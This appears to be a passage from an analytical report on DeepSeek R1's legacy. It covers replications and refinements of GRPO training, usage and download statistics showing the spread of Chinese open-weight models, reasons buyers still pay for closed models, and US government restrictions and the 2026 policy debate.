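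Some replicators did no more than train models on R1's outputs. Two such projects, AM and Light-R1, scored 72.7% and 73.0% on the AIME with 32-billion-parameter models, matching the 72.6% of DeepSeek's own distilled model of that size. A third, LIMO, reached 57.1% with just 817 training examples, though not all of them came from R1. These results confirm that R1's outputs are good training data, but they don't test the method DeepSeek used to train R1.

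Other groups repeated the reinforcement learning itself. Five days after R1's release, researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology reported training a 7-billion-parameter model on only 8,000 mathematics problems. Its AIME score rose from 16.7% to 33.3% and its MATH score from 52.4% to 77.2%. *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (2025) lists several more replications, including TinyZero, a low-cost version from Berkeley, and DeepScaleR, which used 40,000 problems to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model. These independent successes leave little doubt that the method works.

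Researchers also applied GRPO to software engineering, where DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning because testing each attempt takes too long. SWE-RL avoided the tests by comparing the model's repair of a program with the one that human programmers had made. The model solved 41.0% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Verified, according to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025).

As more people used GRPO, they found faults in it. If all the responses in a group are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses DAPO, a revision of GRPO that keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong response. *AgentMath* (2025) adopts other changes from DAPO, dropping the penalty for drifting from the earlier model and letting training raise the probability of unlikely tokens further so that the model explores more.

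Dividing by the standard deviation has a side effect too. If a share p of the responses is correct, the advantage of a correct one works out as

A = √((1 − p) / p)

With one correct response in 16, this is about 3.9, and with eight it is 1. A single lucky guess on a very hard question can therefore have a large influence on training. Another variant, Dr. GRPO, leaves out the division. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) relates all three algorithms through this standard deviation.

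These corrections show that GRPO was imperfect, but also that it had become the common starting point. In 2026 researchers were still defining their own algorithms by how they differed from it. Few pieces of mere engineering remain a reference point for later research in this way, and that is the best argument for placing DeepSeek's work in the middle grade.

### Later candidates

The most direct attempt to go further was *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), in which researchers at Renmin University and Ant Group in China applied the R1-Zero approach to a model with a trillion parameters. They kept GRPO's way of calculating advantages but had to deal with responses that kept getting longer.

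In the first stage, the researchers gave every token equal weight, so a 10,000-token response counted ten times as much as a 1,000-token one. The model learned to reason at length but became repetitive. They then collected its shortest correct responses, had the model remove redundant passages, and fine-tuned the original base model on the result. When they resumed reinforcement learning, they gave each response equal weight regardless of length, as *DeepSeekMath* had done in 2024.

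Tang and colleagues found that the trillion-parameter model learned from fewer examples and reached higher scores than one with 104 billion parameters. They also describe an early phase in which the model learned to solve new kinds of problem, followed by a long phase in which it became more reliable at problems it could already solve. This bears on Kambhampati's point because, if they are right, reinforcement learning does more than bring out the base model's best guesses.

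By Hassabis's standard, this is still a refinement of a known method. Tang and colleagues describe the model as comparable to frontier models at mathematics, not better.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a weaker example of invention than its scores might suggest. Shen reports that some researchers pointed to its technical innovations in July 2026, but K3 came close to models that American companies had already released and did not surpass them. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, which cut the memory a model needs while answering, is a clearer invention, but it cannot count as a new transformer because it modifies only one part of the existing one.

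None of these meets Hassabis's standard, and he was right that R1 didn't either. But the standard takes years to apply. Most people first felt the transformer's effects when ChatGPT was released, about five years after the transformer was published. If a Chinese laboratory had published something equally important in 2025, Hassabis might not have recognised it by January 2026. OpenAI's o1 was also a transformer, yet it changed what the whole industry built. A fairer test is whether a Chinese company has been first to do something as important as o1, and R1 fails it because o1 came earlier.

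Hassabis mainly blamed "mindset" for the lack of breakthroughs, while Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, put more weight on computing. According to TechCentral.ie, Lin gave Chinese companies less than a 20% chance of overtaking the American giants within three to five years, because of the difference in computing infrastructure. Exploratory research uses a lot of chip time on ideas that fail, so a company short of chips has good reason to follow methods that others have shown to work. More chips should lead Chinese laboratories to take more risks if Lin is right, but will mostly help them catch up faster if Hassabis is.

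## How widely Chinese open models spread

A company can change a market without inventing anything or taking the lead. If its model is good enough, free to download and cheap to run, some customers will stop paying for a better one. Investors in January 2025 worried mostly about chip sales, but R1 also threatened companies that sell access to models whose weights they keep private. That threat is the main reason to think the alarm about R1 had a real basis.

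### Traffic on OpenRouter

Taboga estimated how many tokens customers of the marketplace OpenRouter used in three separate weeks, and how many of them went to the closed models of four American laboratories (Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI). The last column is the difference:

| Week beginning | All tokens | Closed models of the four laboratories | Their share | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
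| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 trillion | 0.34 trillion | 64% | 0.19 trillion |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 trillion | 4.61 trillion | 62% | 2.88 trillion |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 trillion | 13.19 trillion | 23% | 44.81 trillion |

Hassabis spoke at Davos during the second of these weeks. The four laboratories' share of traffic had fallen only two percentage points in the year since R1, so the figures then supported his judgement. Six months later their share was less than a quarter.

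Use of their closed models almost tripled between January and July 2026, reaching 39 times its level when R1 came out. Their share fell because use of all other models grew more than fifteenfold in those six months.

OpenRouter serves mainly developers, who can switch models easily and have good reason to look for a low price. Its figures exclude people who use ChatGPT directly and companies that buy straight from OpenAI or Anthropic. Besides Chinese models, the remaining 77% includes Meta's and Mistral's models, closed models from other companies, and open models from the four laboratories.

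*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) gives Chinese models' share of use on OpenRouter, but only among open models. Counting the ten most used open models each month, that share rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months to January 2026. Closed American models kept nearly all of their share over the same period, so Chinese companies seem to have taken customers from other open models in 2025. Meta's Llama lost the most, falling from 37.4% of open-model tokens in January 2025 to zero a year later. By then DeepSeek had 31.1% and the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi had 27.2%. Mark Zuckerberg had said two days after the sell-off that the open standard should be American, but Chinese models soon led among open models on OpenRouter.

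Huxiu's *美国科技行业联名反对封禁中国开放权重模型，称其已成基础设施* (2026) reports that Chinese models account for up to 46% of American token use, and that 80% of the open-source AI start-ups pitching to Andreessen Horowitz had built on Chinese models. The 80% figure excludes start-ups that use closed models, so it does not mean that 80% of all American AI start-ups depend on Chinese models.

### Downloads

Developers publish open models on the website Hugging Face, which counts downloads. Lambert and Brand tracked about 1,500 language models there and added up their downloads since November 2023:

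| Home of the developer | Total by March 2025 | Total by March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 97 million | 1.15 billion |
| United States | 177 million | 723 million |
| Europe | 65 million | 163 million |

China overtook the United States in late July 2025. In a broader count of models on the site, Hugging Face (2026) found that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads over the past year, more than any other country's.

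Alibaba's Qwen models account for 942 million of the 1.15 billion downloads of Chinese models, or about 82%, so most of the spread did not come from DeepSeek. Lambert and Brand call the release of Qwen 2.5 in September 2024, four months before R1, a pivotal moment in Qwen's rise. Alibaba offers models in many sizes, including small ones that run on ordinary computers, while DeepSeek is better known for very large ones.

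Download counts are a rough measure of use. An automated software test may download the same small model thousands of times, while a company can download a large model once and serve millions of people with it. This favours Qwen, since models with fewer than 10 billion parameters make up about three-quarters of the downloads. DeepSeek does much better on OpenRouter, where customers pay for what they use.

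Qwen also leads in research papers, a separate measure of use. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that among papers using a single family of models, 22.0% used Qwen, 8.6% Llama and 3.0% DeepSeek. Chinese families made up 60.5% of the open-weight use in these papers.

R1 did change the behaviour of other Chinese companies. According to Hugging Face, China's AI industry "steered heavily into open source" after R1's release. Baidu went from publishing nothing on the site in 2024 to publishing more than 100 models and other projects in 2025. ByteDance and Tencent each increased their releases eight- or ninefold, and MiniMax, which had preferred closed models, also changed course. The evidence for R1's influence is mostly the timing, but several companies changing direction within a year of its release is unlikely to be a coincidence. R1 also became the most liked model on the site.

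*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, describes how low prices and free weights can attract users who adapt and improve the models, and how those improvements then attract more users. By March 2026 developers had made over 100,000 variants of Qwen.

### DeepSeek outside the West

Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026), published twelve days before the Davos interview, put DeepSeek's market share at 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia. Microsoft estimated that use in Africa was two to four times as high as in other regions. Use remained low in North America and Europe, and was minimal in Israel and South Korea, where people already had services that suited them.

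DeepSeek's chatbot was free and needed no credit card, and Huawei and other Chinese companies promoted it through African telecom services. In Belarus, Cuba and Russia, it had little American competition because American services face restrictions there. A high share in those three countries is therefore weak evidence that customers would choose DeepSeek over ChatGPT. Africa is a better test, and it matters more to American companies that hope to find their next users there.

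The African estimate is also the least certain. Microsoft measures AI use with anonymised data from its own products, then adjusts for differences in devices, internet access and population. Bright Simons of the Ghanaian think tank IMANI said there was no "scientifically rigorous way" to tell whether DeepSeek was pulling ahead in Africa, according to *Microsoft warns that China is winning AI race outside the west*, but he thought price pushed Africans towards Llama or Chinese models. ClickOrlando (2026) notes that Microsoft has a vested interest in AI adoption, and reports that Microsoft's researchers found DeepSeek had increased AI use across the developing world. Some of DeepSeek's users there were therefore probably new to AI rather than former users of an American service.

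These figures count chatbot users, mostly in places where American companies earned little. An investor could reasonably have ignored them when valuing Nvidia, but a government that cares whose technology other countries depend on could not. In his answer at Davos, Hassabis discussed who leads and did not mention this dependence.

### Why many buyers still pay for closed models

Closed models handled about 80% of OpenRouter's tokens between May and September 2025, according to research that Taboga cites and that the MIT Sloan School of Management summarised in January 2026. This figure covers every company's closed models, so it isn't directly comparable with the 62% above. Customers paid an average of $1.86 per million tokens for closed models, about eight times the $0.23 they paid for open ones, although open models reached about 90% of the closed models' performance. The researchers estimated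 the potential gain from switching to open models at about $25 billion a year.

Taboga explains the premium mainly by what comes with the model:

- Integration. A company buys a working service, such as a coding assistant with access to its files and tools. The weights are one part of it, and someone has to build the rest.
- Reliability. Running a large model quickly for many users takes chips and skilled staff. Moonshot AI had to pause new subscriptions within days of launching Kimi K3, because it could not serve everyone who wanted it.
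- Legal assurance. Banks, hospitals and public bodies need a supplier that accepts liability and documents how it handles data. Chinese laws that require companies to cooperate with state intelligence make a Chinese supplier harder to accept.
- The cost of moving. Staff have to rebuild connections to other software, adapt their instructions to the new model and test everything again.

Customers who run a model on their own machines need not send any data to China, which removes part of the legal concern. However, they must do all the work of running the model themselves, and any flaws from training remain in the weights.

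A large enough saving can overcome an American customer's reluctance to use DeepSeek. One developer estimated that an hour of AI-assisted coding cost about $10 with a leading American model and less than 50 cents with DeepSeek. The start-up Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek and saved several million dollars. Dan Ives had predicted in January 2025 that no large American company would build its AI systems on DeepSeek. Lindy's switch doesn't prove him wrong, because Lindy is not a large company.

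The price gap also means that token shares exaggerate how much money the American laboratories lost. Suppose that the four laboratories charged the average closed price in July 2026 and everyone else charged the average open price. The four would then have received

0.23 × $1.86 / (0.23 × $1.86 + 0.77 × $0.23) ≈ 71%

of what customers spent, compared with about 93% in January 2025. Prices had changed by 2026, and some of the other models were expensive, K3 among them, so the true share could well have been lower. But a laboratory with 23% of the tokens may still take most of the revenue.

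### Open-weight releases by American companies

American companies also began to compete by releasing free models. OpenAI released its GPT-OSS reasoning models with open weights in August 2025, and some of them run on consumer hardware. Nvidia introduced its Nemotron 3 family in December, in some cases releasing the training data as well. Google continued to release its smaller Gemma models.

R1 cannot have prompted all of this, since Google had released Gemma 2 in July 2024 and Meta had been publishing Llama for longer. A connection is more plausible for GPT-OSS. Hugging Face writes that GPT-OSS, Gemma and OLMo, a model from an American non-profit, became more urgent as Western organisations looked for alternatives to Chinese models. But those organisations were responding to Chinese open models in general, by then mostly Qwen, and neither Hugging Face nor Taboga quotes OpenAI naming R1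 as its reason for releasing GPT-OSS. Taboga compares the releases to how software companies eventually embraced open-source programs and made their money from the services around them.

Lambert and Brand compared each model's downloads with a target for models of its size. Two American models, the largest GPT-OSS model and Nemotron 3 Super, reached roughly 17 to 20 times their targets, while DeepSeek's V3.2 fell well short of its target.

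### Restrictions on DeepSeek in government

Australia banned DeepSeek's products from federal government systems on 4 February 2025, 15 days after R1's release, and the Czech government adopted a similar restriction in July. In the United States, Trump signed the annual defence law on 18 December 2025, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Under the text in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, the Defense Department had 30 days to remove any AI developed by DeepSeek or High-Flyer from its systems, and contractors may not use it in their work for the department. The Secretary of Defense can grant exceptions for purposes such as research or security testing. The law also bars intelligence agencies from using DeepSeek, Tech Policy Press reported.

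Section 1532 has the closest connection to R1, though it is still indirect. The section does not mention R1, but it names DeepSeek and leaves out Alibaba, whose models developers download far more often. For other Chinese companies' AI, the Secretary only has to consider a ban. Lawmakers evidently had DeepSeek in mind because it was famous, and its fame came from R1.

These modest restrictions protect government data and leave private companies free to use any model they like, so they are hard to describe as an overreaction to R1. The No Adversarial AI Act, a bill that would extend the ban to all federal agencies and all AI from adversary countries, had not passed by August 2026.

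### The American debate of July 2026

Officials had considered going much further. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), the Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List in 2025, which would have cut off American access unless the government granted a licence. The White House considered an order allowing American companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for any breach. Colleagues who feared that regulation would stifle innovation stopped these plans.

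DeepSeek again came close to being added to the list in June 2026. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported that an interagency panel had approved adding it and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

Kimi K3 revived the wider debate a month later. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that officials defended open models and ordinary distillation but accused Moonshot of theft, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and the Entity List would be "on the table". On 22 July, 179 start-ups signed a letter against a ban. Huxiu reports that nearly half of those surveyed had built products directly on Chinese open models.

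Two days later, Nvidia and Microsoft led a second letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Nvidia, 2026), which compares open models to the open-source software that now supports most of the internet. It had 235 signatories by 2 August (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed late. According to a New York Times report cited in The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*, OpenAI and Anthropic were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models at the same time. Many signatories also had money at stake. Microsoft and Google, for example, sell access to Chinese models.

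The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source* reports that the administration then shelved the harshest options for the time being and turned to making American models more competitive. The administration's voluntary framework for testing new models, finished in August, left out open models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) called the treatment of Chinese ones "far from resolved". Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposed requiring every model, whatever its origin, to pass tests for risks such as cyberattacks and bioweapons.

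K3 set off this debate, and none of these accounts traces it back to R1. But the officials' worry that American companies would come to rely on cheap Chinese models first arose with R1. By July 2026 many of them did, so a ban would have hurt American start-ups directly and disrupted far more than it would have in January 2025.

A November 2026 Commerce Department rule blocks Chinese AI companies from using advanced American chips remotely, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). The rule does not stop Americans from using Chinese models, but together with the crackdown on distillation it may leave Chinese companies with weaker models to give away.
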